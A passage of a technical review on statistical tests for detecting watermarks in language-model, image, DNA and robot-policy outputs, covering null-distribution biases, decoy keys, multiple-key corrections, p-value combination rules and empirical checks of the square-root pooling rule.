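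### False alarms about a model's training data

Testing whether someone trained a model on another model's watermarked output involves pooling much more text. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, call such output radioactive if it leaves a detectable trace in the new model. The green list for one context cannot be predicted from the green list for another, so the new model can learn the watermark only for contexts that occurred in its training data. This makes the trace weak, and the test therefore scores hundreds of thousands of tokens or more.

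In their main experiment, Llama-2-chat-7B, a small open model from Meta, generated 100,000 instructions with answers, using a green-list watermark with a context of two tokens. They then trained an older model, Llama-1-7B, on mixtures containing different shares of watermarked text. With access to the trained model's weights, an investigator feeds the model watermarked text and scores the token it predicts at each position. If the model is available only as a service, the investigator sends it watermarked instructions and scores its answers. Both tests use watermarked input because it recreates the contexts in which the trained model might have learned the watermark.

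Prompting the model with watermarked text causes a false alarm. Even a model that was never trained on watermarked data copies phrases from its prompt, and those phrases contain more green tokens than expected by chance. This is clearest when the prompt tells the model to repeat a sentence, but it also happens when the model only predicts the next token. If a watermarked passage contains "The weather is nice" twice, any competent model will predict "nice" the second time because the phrase is already in its context.

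Sander and colleagues ran the test on a model trained only on unwatermarked text. With a valid test, the p-values should average 0.5:

| Access to the model | Each distinct pair scored once | Contexts already in the input also skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.053 | 0.46 |
| Service only | below 10⁻³⁰ | 0.42 |

The middle column already uses ordinary deduplication, which removes repeats among the scored tokens. This misses a phrase copied once from the prompt, because the phrase appears only once among the scored tokens. Skipping every token whose context already appeared in the watermarked prompt fixes the problem. When the test uses predictions directly, the fix is to skip every token whose context appeared anywhere earlier in the text available to the model.

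With a quarter of the vocabulary green and a million scored tokens, a small bias is enough to produce a p-value of 10⁻³⁰, since only 25.5% of the tokens need to be green instead of 25%. If copied tokens were green 65% of the time, one copied token in 80 would be enough to cause this bias.

The corrected test can still detect real training. With access to the weights, it gave p-values below 10⁻⁵ when 5% of the training data was watermarked, even though the input contained none of the training texts. There is less evidence that the test is valid at such a strict threshold. Each average in the table comes from a small number of runs, and in larger checks the p-values still averaged slightly below 0.5. The researchers suspect that phrases shorter than the scored ones leave some dependence. Nobody ran the test on 100,000 unexposed models, so a p-value of 10⁻⁵ relies on the theoretical null distribution.

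The same paper gives an example of bias from a wrong assumption about language. An earlier type of watermark replaces words with synonyms, and its test assumes that natural text uses each synonym at a fixed rate. On unwatermarked text, the test's p-value was 0.76 for 10 lines, 0.16 for 100, 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for 500 and 8.8 × 10⁻¹³ for 1,000, so a check on 10 or 100 lines would have missed the bias. The last two p-values correspond to one-sided z-scores of 5.05 and 7.05. Their ratio is 1.40, close to the √2 that a constant bias would produce when the sample doubles.

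### Exact thresholds and decoy keys

The easiest threshold to justify comes from an exact null distribution. After removing repeats across the whole batch, the investigator uses the scheme's exact distribution to find the threshold for the number of tokens or bytes that remain. This takes no extra effort and works for a false-positive rate of one in a million as well as for 1%, but it requires access to the token scores and a correct list of which scores are independent.

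Decoy keys need fewer assumptions. The investigator scores the suspect batch with the real key and with K random wrong keys, using the same software and the same pooling. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / (K + 1).

If the operator drew the real key in the same way as the decoys, and the texts are independent of that key, the real key is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The p-value is therefore valid for any N and any pattern of repetition, without a normal approximation. The smallest possible p-value with K decoys is 1/(K + 1), so an FPR of 1% requires at least 99 decoys, and an FPR of one in a million requires at least 999,999.

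This is still random-key validity, but it limits how high the FPR can be when many keys share a bias. The FPR averages α over all keys, so if a share s of the keys has a particular bias, the average FPR among those keys cannot exceed α/s. In the example with one shared token, half the keys have a positive bias, so decoys keep the average FPR among them to at most 2% at any N. The limit doesn't help with a fault that affects only one key in a thousand, because α/s is then greater than 1.

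Decoy keys also fail to reveal copying. If an unexposed model repeats watermarked phrases from its prompt, those phrases score high under the real key but not under the decoys. The test then detects a real watermark that came from the prompt rather than from training.

### Matched unwatermarked batches

To check the key in use, the investigator needs unwatermarked sequences that resemble the suspect ones in language, subject, format and length. Based on the byte-watermark results, a threshold set on raw scores from English web pages would be far too low for Chinese pages. For answers to a prompt, the best match is usually output from the same model with its watermark switched off.

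The investigator then divides these sequences into groups of N, the size of the suspect batch, removes repeats in the same way, and computes a pooled score for each group. With G groups, setting the threshold at the j-th highest score gives an average FPR of j/(G + 1). This requires that the groups share no sequences and that an unwatermarked suspect batch would behave like one more group.

An average FPR of 1% leaves room for bad luck. With 99 groups and the highest score as the threshold, the real FPR can easily be anywhere from 0.03% to 3.7%. With 999 groups and the tenth-highest score, the range narrows to between 0.5% and 1.7%. An investigator who wants 95% confidence that the real FPR is no higher than stated needs more groups than the average requires, even with the highest score as the threshold:

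| Stated FPR | Groups for the right average | Groups for 95% confidence | Sequences for 95% confidence at N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 299,500 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | about 3 million | about 300 million |

The more cases a test handles, the lower its false-positive rate (FPR) has to be. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, notes that with billions of images uploaded to Facebook each day, an FPR of 0.1% would mean millions of false detections daily. Nobody can collect enough matched groups to check an FPR low enough for that volume. An operator can instead set the strict threshold from an exact distribution or decoys, and use a few hundred matched groups to check for bias.

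A cheaper method estimates only the mean. The investigator scores M matched unwatermarked sequences with the key in use and subtracts their average from every suspect score. This removes a bias that the two sets share, including one from a stock phrase. Because the average is itself uncertain, the threshold has to rise from z_α to

z_α √(1 + N/M).

For N = 100 and an FPR of 1%, the threshold is 3.29 with 100 matched sequences and 2.44 with 1,000. The formula assumes that scores have a standard deviation of 1 and that the pooled score is roughly normal, so it works better for an FPR of 1% than for an FPR of one in a million.

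### Testing many keys

An operator may have given each customer a separate key, or replaced its key every month. An investigator who tries all of them gets one chance of a false positive per key. With K independent tests at an FPR of α each, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − α)^K, which is 63% for 100 keys at 1%. The Šidák correction keeps the overall FPR at α by testing each key at

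α_K = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/K).

For a fixed batch and independently drawn keys, the scores under different keys are independent, so the correction is exact. The simpler Bonferroni correction tests each key at α/K. It is slightly stricter and does not need independence. The following figures are for an overall FPR of 1% and μ = 1:

| Keys tested | Threshold | TPR with 16 sequences | Sequences for a TPR of 95% |
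|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 95% | 16 |
| 10 | 3.09 | 82% | 23 |
| 100 | 3.72 | 61% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 4.26 | 40% | 35 |
| 1 million | 5.61 | 5% | 53 |

Searching a million keys takes little more than three times as many sequences as searching one, so a large search is feasible if the investigator can collect more sequences. But searching more keys magnifies the effect of any error in the null distribution, because the thresholds lie further out in the tail. If the null scores have a standard deviation of 1.33 instead of 1, the corrected search has an overall FPR of about 10% with ten keys and 49% with 1,000.

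The correction has to count every variant the investigator tries, not only keys. When the source of a text is unknown, a token-level detector may have to try several tokenizers. Wang and Li ran five existing detectors on human text with six tokenizers each, at an FPR of 1% per tokenizer. The searches flagged 5.4% to 5.8% of the texts, close to the 5.85% expected from independent tests. A search over ten keys and six tokenizers therefore counts as 60 tests. The search also fails if it leaves out the right tokenizer. The green-list detector's TPR fell from 99.6% to under 2% with the wrong tokenizers.

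If one key may have produced the whole batch, the investigator should pool the scores separately for each key and then take the highest pooled score. Picking the best key for each sequence before pooling greatly inflates the pooled score. With ten keys, the highest of ten independent null scores averages 1.54, so the pooled score of ten unwatermarked sequences would average 4.9, and the test would flag nearly every such batch even at the corrected threshold of 3.09.

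## Combining the scores into one decision

The pooled score adds the z-scores with equal weights, a rule called Stouffer's method. Other rules do better when the signal is uneven or when only a few sequences carry the watermark.

### Five rules compared

For ten sequences and an FPR of 1%, the main rules are these:

- The equal-weight sum flags the batch if the scores add up to more than 2.33√10, or 7.36.
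- A weighted sum gives the sequences with a stronger expected signal more influence.
- Fisher's method turns each score into its p-value p and adds up −2 ln p. Under the null the total follows a chi-squared distribution with 2N degrees of freedom, so the limit for ten sequences is 37.6.
- The smallest p-value flags the batch if any single score exceeds 3.09, the threshold that allows for ten chances of a false positive.
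- A vote counts the sequences with a positive score. Nine or ten positive scores out of ten have a probability of 11/1,024 under the null, which is an FPR of 1.07%.

Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, start from an old theorem that every reasonable rule of this kind is the best one against some alternative. The choice therefore depends on how the investigator expects the signal to be spread. These are the TPRs for three sets of ten independent sequences whose scores are normal with standard deviation 1:

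| Rule | All ten have mean 1 | Five have mean 2, five 0.2 | One has mean 5, nine 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 80% | 88% | 23% |
| Sum weighted by the true means | 80% | 98% | 99.6% |
| Fisher's method | 73% | 92% | 83% |
| Smallest p-value | 17% | 53% | 97% |
| Vote on the sign | 51% | 28% | 2% |

When all the means are equal, no test with the same FPR detects the watermark more often than a test on the sum, because the likelihood ratio depends on the scores only through their sum.

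The vote loses power because a score of 0.1 counts as much as a score of 3. Counting the texts that pass their own test is worse still. If the investigator tests each text at an FPR of 1% and requires two of the ten to pass, the batch has a TPR of 23% at an FPR of 0.4%. The best vote of this kind uses a lower threshold and requires more texts to pass it. Requiring five scores above 1.03 gives a TPR of 59% at an FPR of 1%. A vote makes sense mainly when a detection service returns only yes or no for each text.

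Fisher's method lies between the sum and the smallest p-value because −2 ln p grows quickly as p approaches zero. The *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007) quotes the psychologists Darlington and Hayes, who observed that Stouffer's method gives the smaller combined p-value when the individual p-values are similar. For example, ten p-values of 0.1 combine to 0.000025 with Stouffer's method and 0.0008 with Fisher's. If one p-value is one in ten million and the other nine are 0.5, Stouffer's method gives 0.05 and Fisher's gives 0.001.

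Fisher's method and the smallest p-value depend more on accurate p-values than the sum does, because they use the far tail of each score directly. For ten Gumbel-max texts of 60 tokens, taking the threshold from the normal curve raises the FPR from 1% to about 2.6% for the smallest p-value, but only to 1.16% for the sum. An investigator who uses Fisher's method or the smallest p-value should calculate each text's p-value from the exact null distribution.

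Correlation between sequences also affects the rules differently. *Optimally weighted Z-test is a powerful method for combining probabilities* (Zaykin, 2011) shows how to correct a weighted sum when the correlations are known, by adding 2wᵢwⱼrᵢⱼ to the variance in the denominator for each pair of scores with correlation rᵢⱼ. The chi-squared threshold for Fisher's method fails under correlation and is harder to correct. A test based on the smallest p-value stays valid under any correlation if it uses the Bonferroni threshold.

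### Fisher's method inside a single text

The usual Gumbel-max detector already applies Fisher's method to tokens. A token with number u has p-value 1 − u, so the sum of −ln(1−u) is half of Fisher's total. Using Fisher's method for tokens and Stouffer's for texts is consistent, because a whole text's score is close to normal even though a single token's score is not.

Fisher's method does not suit every watermark. In the black-box scheme of Bahri and Wieting, the detector adds up the pseudorandom numbers of the released tokens. When they combined the token p-values with Fisher's method instead, the AUC fell from 90.2% to 86.3% with two one-token candidates. The shape of the p-value distribution probably explains the loss. The generator keeps the larger of two uniform numbers, which makes small p-values at most twice as common as under the null. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy prove that Fisher's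 method is best when the density of the p-values rises without limit near zero. In this scheme the density rises less steeply, and the best rule is Karl Pearson's, which adds up −ln(1−p) and behaves much like a plain sum when the p-values are small.

### Choosing the weights

Suppose sequence i has mean score μᵢ, and the investigator gives it the weight wᵢ. The weighted pooled score is

Z = (w₁z₁ + … + w_N z_N) / √(w₁² + … + w_N²).

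Under the null, the weighted pooled score has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for any weights fixed in advance. With the watermark, its mean is Σwᵢμᵢ / √Σwᵢ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this mean is at most √Σμᵢ², with equality when the weights are proportional to the μᵢ. If the watermarked scores also have equal variances, these weights give the highest TPR whenever the mean pooled score can exceed the threshold.

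In the second set from the table, equal weights give a mean pooled score of 11/√10 = 3.48. The best weights raise it to √20.2 = 4.49, which lifts the TPR from 88% to 98%. Leaving out the weak sequences also gives 98%. The weights don't have to be exact, since weighting the strong sequences twice as heavily as the weak ones, instead of ten times, still gives 97%. But weighting the weak sequences ten times as heavily as the strong ones lowers the TPR to 7.5%.

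Large differences in weight make the normal approximation less accurate because a few sequences dominate the sum. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy measure this with an effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which is about 6 for the ten sequences with the best weights.

### Pooling all tokens into one score

The investigator can also ignore the boundaries between texts and calculate one z-score from all their tokens. If text i has Tᵢ scored tokens, this score equals

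(√T₁ z₁ + … + √T_N z_N) / √(T₁ + … + T_N),

a weighted sum with weights √Tᵢ. If every token carries the same average signal, μᵢ is also proportional to √Tᵢ, and token pooling gives the best weights automatically.

With nine texts of 60 tokens and one of 600, where the short texts have μ = 1, equal weights give a TPR of 94% and token pooling gives 98%. Weighting by the token count instead of its square root also gives 94%, because the long text then counts for too much. Zaykin traced part of an earlier poor result for weighted sums to this mistake. In Zaykin's simulations of eight samples of 10 to 1,280 observations, square-root weights were as good as a single test on all the data. At an FPR of 1% and a moderate effect, square-root weights had a TPR of 57.9% and the single test had 58.0%, compared with 53.0% for a weighted version of Fisher's method.

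Token pooling does badly when the longest text has the weakest signal per token. If the 600-token text in the example is a list of fixtures with no usable entropy, token pooling detects 40% of such batches, equal weights detect 70%, and testing the nine short texts alone detects 75%. When effects differed between samples in Zaykin's simulations, square-root weights gave a TPR of 63.4% and weights based on the true effects gave 71.9%.

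### Weights that keep the false-positive rate

The true means are rarely known, and Zaykin warns that estimating them from the same scores being tested makes the test invalid. If an investigator weights each of ten sequences by its own score and drops those with negative scores, the weighted pooled score is the square root of the sum of the squared positive scores. This pooled score exceeds 2.33 in 37% of batches with no watermark.

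The investigator can safely choose the weights using a pilot on other sequences or any property of the text measured without the key, such as length, language or entropy under a similar model. Once repeats are removed, such properties are unrelated to the null scores.

Weights of this kind can also help within a text. According to Lattimore, even a rough substitute for the original model can greatly improve detection by showing which tokens had real alternatives. In one example, weighting reduces the text length needed from order 1/β² to order 1/β, where a smaller β means the text is harder to detect.

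### Sets that are only partly watermarked

As with mixed batches of images, the required N grows as 1/ε² if only a fraction ε of the sequences is watermarked. With μ = 1 and one watermarked sequence in ten, summing the scores takes about 1,600 sequences to reach a TPR of 95% at an FPR of 1%. An investigator who knew which sequences were watermarked would need only 16 of those, or a batch of about 160, so not knowing raises the required N about tenfold.

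When only a few sequences are watermarked but each has a high score, the smallest p-value detects them. A single sequence whose score has a mean of 5 exceeds 3.09 in 97% of cases. In the sum, nine unwatermarked scores dilute it to a mean of 5/√10 = 1.58, well below the threshold. The smallest p-value can therefore be a good choice without being optimal, although Heard and Rubin-Delanchy consider it very hard to justify in practice because the alternative against which it is exactly optimal is so artificial.

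Both rules do poorly in a case between these. Suppose 30 of 1,000 sequences are watermarked, each with a mean score of 2.5. At an FPR of 1%, the sum detects 52% of such sets and the smallest p-value detects 70%, but counting the scores above 2 detects 94%. An unwatermarked set has about 23 scores above 2 on average, and this set has about 43. The counting rule flags any set with at least 35.

The best cutoff for counting depends on the unknown strength and number of the watermarked sequences. A method called Higher Criticism tries them all. For each cutoff c, let K be the number of scores above c and π the probability that a null score exceeds c. The statistic is the largest value, over all c, of

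(K − Nπ) / √(Nπ(1−π)).

Searching over cutoffs makes an extreme score more likely by chance, so the investigator has to set the threshold by simulating the whole search under the null. Related methods modify Fisher's total similarly. Zaykin, Zhivotovsky and colleagues (2002), in *Truncated product method for combining p-values*, multiply only the p-values below a fixed limit, because near-null results weaken the ordinary product. *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (2022) describes versions that use only the smallest p-values, with the number determined by the data.

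Researchers have studied this problem most closely for the tokens of an edited text. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a share n^(−p) of the n tokens in a Gumbel-max text still carries the watermark, and that the model's most likely token at each position had probability 1 − n^(−q). As n grows, some test can detect the watermark if q + 2p < 1, and no test can if q + 2p > 1. Detectors that add up token scores work only if q + p < 1/2. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, for instance, some test can detect the watermark, but these detectors cannot.

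The sum fails there because the evidence is concentrated in a few tokens. When the model is almost certain of the next word, an unlikely token is chosen only if its u is very close to 1, so the few unlikely tokens that appear have extreme scores and the others add mostly noise. An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how concentrated the evidence can be. On 400-token texts from a small model at low temperature, the sum had a TPR of 87.8% at an FPR of 1%. Replacing a random 5% of the tokens with synonyms reduced the TPR to 64.7%, and overwriting the 5% of tokens that had the strongest signal reduced it to 30.2%.

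Their test, Tr-GoF, generalizes Higher Criticism but ignores the very smallest p-values for stability. It reaches the q + 2p = 1 boundary without requiring p or q as inputs. It is a goodness-of-fit test, meaning it compares the whole distribution of token scores with the null distribution. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (He, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such tests with existing detectors on three open models. For 400-token Gumbel-max texts at a temperature of 0.3, the best existing detector missed 15.1% of watermarked texts, Tr-GoF missed 5.7% and a simple chi-squared test missed 2.9%. At 200 tokens, Tr-GoF was slightly worse than the best existing detector.

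Part of that advantage comes from repetition, which is common at low temperatures but also distorts the scores of unwatermarked text. The tests of He and colleagues flagged between 0.4% and 1.5% of human-written texts, but that low rate may not hold for the repetitive output of an unwatermarked model. An investigator should therefore deduplicate a batch before applying such a test. For green-list watermarks, the tests offer no gain at the token level, because each token is either green or red and the number of green tokens already captures all the evidence.

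### What a positive result establishes

All of these rules test the hypothesis that none of the sequences is watermarked. Rejecting it shows that at least one is, but not which one or how many. With ten sequences at μ = 1, the sum detects the watermark 80% of the time, but each sequence has only a 1.8% chance of exceeding the corrected threshold of 3.09 on its own. If ten students each hand in one such essay, a positive pooled score doesn't justify accusing any particular student.

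A positive result can apply to the whole set if something other than the test shows that the sequences share a source. For example, if all ten outputs come from one model that either uses the key or does not, the pooled scores are evidence about whether the model uses it. The investigator usually has no such information about found texts or web pages.

To learn how many sequences are watermarked, the investigator can use a partial-conjunction test, whose null hypothesis is that at most b of the N sequences are watermarked. The investigator drops the b highest scores, adds up the rest, divides by √(N−b) and applies the usual threshold. If the null hypothesis is true, at least N−b sequences are unwatermarked. The N−b lowest scores cannot add up to more than the scores of any N−b unwatermarked sequences, so the FPR is at most α however high the watermarked sequences score.

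Ten scores of 2.9, 2.4, 2.2, 1.9, 1.7, 1.5, 1.3, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 have a pooled score of 5.06. Without the highest four, the pooled score is 2.69, which still passes at an FPR of 1%. Without the highest five, it is 2.19, which fails, so the investigator can conclude that at least five of the ten sequences are watermarked. The investigator can remove the b highest scores for b = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the test fails, without correcting for multiple tests. This is because overstating the number of watermarked sequences requires the test to pass when b equals the true number, which happens with probability at most α. If instead one score is 5.5 and the other nine add up to 2.5, the pooled score of 2.53 passes, but it falls to 0.83 without the highest score, so the investigator can conclude only that at least one sequence is watermarked.

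The test often establishes far fewer watermarked sequences than there are. If all ten sequences have μ = 1 and their ordered scores equal their expected values, it establishes only that at least two are watermarked. Suppose every sequence is watermarked and the investigator wants to show that the watermarked share exceeds η. After the highest share η of the scores is dropped, the expected average of the rest is positive only if μ is above 0.42 for η = 25%, or above 0.80 for η = 50%. Below these values, the TPR tends to zero as N grows, so more sequences do not always help. Even at μ = 1 and η = 25%, the trimmed score grows as about 0.5√N instead of √N.

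Chen's CountScan uses the same trimming, and Chen found that detecting matching tokens worked much better than counting them. In simulations of writers who kept most of their own draft, a detection test flagged at least 80.5% of the documents, but the certified counts covered on average only 10% to 18% of the matching tokens.

### FissionGuard

*FissionGuard* (Wei, Bao and colleagues, 2026) applies partial-conjunction tests to find passages within a long text where more than a set share of the tokens is watermarked. The method has to avoid mistaking strong evidence from a few tokens for a largely watermarked passage, and it has to avoid testing a passage with the same evidence used to select it.

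Their simulations show how serious the first error is. They tested 64-token windows in which at most 25% of the tokens were watermarked, at a nominal error rate of 10%. An ordinary test for any watermark flagged up to 98.5% of the windows, while the partial-conjunction test flagged at most 1.7%. When they made the evidence from the permitted 25% arbitrarily strong, the partial-conjunction test flagged close to 10%. Its error rate is lower in other cases because it has to allow for that worst case.

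To avoid the second error, FissionGuard splits the evidence from every token in two. It converts the token's p-value into a normal score z, draws a random number V from a standard normal distribution, and computes

(z + V)/√2 and (z − V)/√2.

For an unwatermarked token, both values are standard normal and independent. FissionGuard uses the first value to find suspicious passages and only the second to run the partial-conjunction test on them. When a scan of the last 64, 128 and 256 tokens raises an alarm, the method chooses the passage start that gives the highest pooled score. Because a text can contain many passages, the method sets a new significance level before each test to keep the false discovery rate below 10%. Here, that rate is the expected share of reported passages that fall short of the required proportion.

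A simpler approach uses the odd-numbered tokens to find passages and the even-numbered tokens to test them. But if the null hypothesis allows 16 watermarked tokens in a 64-token passage, all 16 could be even-numbered. The test then has to drop 16 of its 32 scores, whereas FissionGuard drops 16 of 64.

Wei and colleagues compared the methods on 800 texts of 4,096 tokens from two open models. They arranged watermarked and ordinary tokens in four ways and set the required share at 25%. FissionGuard's reports covered 93% to 98% of the watermarked tokens, compared with 85% to 97% for the odd–even split, and both methods kept the false discovery rate below 1%. Reporting every suspicious passage without a separate test covered nearly all the watermarked tokens, but 18% to 37% of the reports fell short of the required share.

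The models generated these texts at unusually high temperatures, 1.5 for one and 2.0 for the other, where the watermark is strong and repetition is rare. Wei and colleagues had also used these texts while developing the method. On continuous watermarked passages at a temperature of 1.2, coverage fell to 70% for the first model and 7% for the second.

An investigator with a batch of separate sequences could split their scores in the same way, choosing weights from the first values and testing with the second. The split reduces each mean score to 71% of its original value, so it helps only if the weights improve detection enough to make up for that loss. With five sequences at μ = 2 and five at μ = 0.2, even perfect weights would give a TPR of 80% after the split, compared with 88% for an equal-weight sum of the unsplit scores.

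## Checking the square-root rule against data

The planning formulas assume independent sequences, a stable signal and roughly normal scores. An investigator can check these assumptions by predicting batch detection rates from single sequences and comparing the predictions with the rates observed on real batches.

### The procedure

1. Score a pilot set of watermarked sequences and a matched set of unwatermarked ones, one at a time. Record the mean μ and standard deviation σ₁ of the watermarked scores, and the mean m₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of the unwatermarked scores, which should be 0 and 1.
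2. Write down the predicted rates for several batch sizes before scoring any batch. With threshold c, the TPR is Φ((μ√N − c)/σ₁) and the FPR is Φ((m₀√N − c)/σ₀).
3. Collect new batches, use each sequence only once, and count the batches that pass the threshold.
4. Plot the mean pooled score against √N. Watermarked batches should lie on a straight line through zero with slope μ, and unwatermarked batches should stay at zero. The standard deviation of the pooled scores should be the same at every N.

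Batch sizes with a predicted TPR between about 20% and 90% test the rule best, because almost any formula fits the data near 0% or 100%. With μ = 1, σ₁ = 1 and an FPR of 1%, these are batches of 3 to 13 sequences. A hundred batches are enough to measure a TPR of 80% to within about 8 percentage points.

*Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026) follows several of these precautions for a watermark in model-generated DNA sequences. The analysis plan was fixed before any sequence was generated. It counts each prompt as one independent unit, even though the model produced two sequences per prompt. It also specifies an exact upper confidence limit on the FPR, based on 1,544 held-out prompts. If the detector flagged none of them, the 95% limit would be 0.19%, which is far too high to support a claim of one false positive in a million.

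Measuring μ is safer than deriving it from the design of the watermark. In *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) nudge an agent towards actions determined by the key and the agent's last three actions. They predicted how much the watermark should raise the detection score, then measured the rise on three benchmarks. It was 0.91, 1.12 and 1.42 times the prediction, a discrepancy they attribute to terms that their approximation leaves out. Because N is proportional to 1/μ², someone who planned from the formula would collect 17% too few sequences on the first benchmark and twice as many as necessary on the third.

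### Reading the departures

Each way of failing leaves a different pattern:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Mean score of unwatermarked batches drifts from zero in proportion to √N | Biased null scores |
| Standard deviation of unwatermarked batches is constant but not 1 | Wrong scale for single scores |
| Standard deviation grows with N | Correlated sequences |
| Mean score of watermarked batches bends below the line | Weaker signal in the added sequences, or more tokens lost to deduplication |
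| Means fit the line, but the TPR is wrong at most batch sizes | Wrong σ₁ or wrong threshold |
| TPR is wrong only at small N | Skewed or discrete scores |

A plot of the means alone would miss correlation, which does not bend the line.

*Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) contains an example of a biased null. The model generates each image as a sequence of tokens, and the detector assumes that a quarter of them are green by chance. On 50,000 unwatermarked images, the p-values were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. On extremely long token sequences, they rose to about 0.8 instead of averaging 0.5.

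The model uses only 971 tokens from its vocabulary, and 242 of them are green, a share of 24.92% instead of 25%. This lowers the mean z-score by only 0.06 over 1,000 tokens, but by 0.84 over 220,000 tokens, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.8. The bias makes the test too cautious. With 244 green tokens instead of 242, the bias would have been upward and produced false positives.

To check the spread of the scores, an investigator can convert the TPR and FPR at several thresholds with the inverse of Φ and plot the converted TPR against the converted FPR. If the scores are normal, the points form a straight line with slope σ₀/σ₁. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that a slope below 1 means the scores vary more when the signal is present. A curved line means at least one of the two distributions is not normal.

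### A check that needs only AUCs

Many papers report AUCs but no means or variances. For normal scores with σ₀ = 1, the formula in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) gives an AUC of Φ(μ/√(1 + σ₁²)) for one sequence. Pooling multiplies μ by √N and leaves both standard deviations alone, so

AUC for N sequences = Φ(√N × Φ⁻¹(AUC for one sequence)).

This prediction holds for any σ₁. The image watermark of Yossef and colleagues provides a test. Each of its image categories has a binary code, and longer codes make finer categories. The first three rows are for Stable Diffusion 2.1:

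| Setting | AUC, 1 image | 5 images: predicted | 5 images: measured | 10 images: predicted | 10 images: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 candidates, 4-bit codes | 0.802 | 0.971 | 0.938 | 0.996 | 0.960 |
| 16 candidates, 8-bit codes | 0.879 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| 32 candidates, 12-bit codes | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT Image, 8 candidates | 0.815 | 0.977 | 0.978 | – | – |

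The rule predicts the GPT Image result almost exactly and comes close for the longer codes. With 4-bit codes, however, ten images separate watermarked from unwatermarked batches only as well as about four independent images would. Four bits allow only 16 categories, so a key assigns only 16 scores, and some keys happen to separate the two kinds of image poorly. Pooling cannot correct this. It is probably the main reason for the shortfall, because the shortfall shrinks as the number of categories grows.

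### A watermark for robot policies

Liu and colleagues compared predicted with measured TPRs across many settings. They tested two models that control robots. The π₀.₅ model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, while LingBot-VA first predicts how the scene will change. They ran each model on two task suites, LIBERO-10 for a one-armed robot and RoboTwin for a two-armed one.

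Before each short burst of movement, such a model draws a vector of random noise, x, from a standard normal distribution. In up to five bursts per episode (one attempt at a task), the owner's software replaces it with

√(1 − β²) x + βr,

where r is a vector that looks like standard normal noise but is computed from the key, the episode's public identifier and the position of the burst. The mixture is also standard normal, so the noise has the same distribution as before. The main experiments used β = 1, which replaces the noise with r entirely.

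The detector uses only the movements that the robot carries out. For π₀.₅ on LIBERO-10, these movements take up 7 of the model's 32 output channels. The detector searches for noise that would make the owner's model produce the same movements, and measures how well that noise lines up with r. Raw scores differ between tasks, so the detector also scores the episode with 32 decoy keys. It subtracts the mean of the decoy scores from the raw score and divides by their standard deviation to get a z-score for the episode. It then adds up the z-scores over a group of episodes and sets the threshold from the sums for decoy keys.

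LingBot-VA's watermark could be detected almost perfectly from a single episode. Detection was weaker for π₀.₅, with a single-episode AUC of 0.90 on LIBERO-10 and 0.85 on RoboTwin. With 16 episodes, the TPR at a nominal FPR of 1% was 1.00 in all four settings. The square-root rule predicts this, but it would also predict a TPR of 0.99 for a single-episode AUC of 0.80, so these results hardly test the rule.

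Liu and colleagues' experiments with altered movements provide a better test. They clipped, smoothed, delayed or jittered the robot's commands, then compared the measured TPR with their formula's predictions for different group sizes. The two agreed in 165 of 168 combinations, where agreement meant that they differed by at most 5 percentage points or that the prediction lay within the range expected from resampling. Many combinations were also easy to predict, because detection of LingBot-VA's watermark stayed near its maximum under every alteration.

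All three misses were for π₀.₅ on LIBERO-10, in groups of one or two episodes. One occurred with jitter and two with a two-step delay. Liu and colleagues attribute the misses to skewed episode scores, whose effect fades as the group grows. Their formula is also exact only when the variances are equal.

The published AUCs allow a separate check, using the equal-variance conversion μ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC). These figures are for π₀.₅ on LIBERO-10 at a nominal FPR of 1%:

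| Alteration | AUC, 1 episode | 16 episodes: predicted TPR | 16 episodes: measured | 64 episodes: predicted TPR | 64 episodes: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping, most damaging setting | 0.64 | 38% | 39% | 96% | 97% |
| Smoothing, standard | 0.70 | 74% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| Smoothing, strongest | 0.54 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 9% |
| Jitter, standard | 0.73 | 87% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Jitter, strongest | 0.56 | 7% | 5% | 27% | 17% |
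| Two-step delay | 0.68 | 63% | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Three-step delay | 0.65 | 44% | 26% | 98% | 98% |

Most predictions are within 5 points, including some for weak signals, where the rule could easily have failed. The main exceptions are the delays at 16 episodes. Yet their AUCs were 0.97 and 0.94, exactly as the rule predicts, so the separation between watermarked and plain episodes did grow fourfold.

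The threshold probably explains the lower TPRs. The AUC compares watermarked episodes with plain ones, but the threshold comes from decoy keys. If plain episodes score slightly lower than decoys, the AUC overstates how far the watermarked scores lie above the decoys. The delay figures are also uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives a TPR of 96% for the two-step delay.

Part of the detector tries different time shifts to undo a delay. With this part switched off, a three-step delay reduced the single-episode AUC to 0.48, slightly worse than chance. The TPR was 0% at 16, 32 and 64 episodes, as the rule predicts when μ is not positive.

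### False positives on plain episodes

Liu and colleagues also checked the decoy-key threshold on episodes without a watermark. In three of the four settings, it flagged no more than the nominal 1%. For LingBot-VA on RoboTwin, it flagged 2.0% of single episodes and 2.4% of groups of 16. Liu and colleagues suggest that these unwatermarked episodes contain correlations that weakly align with the keyed noise.

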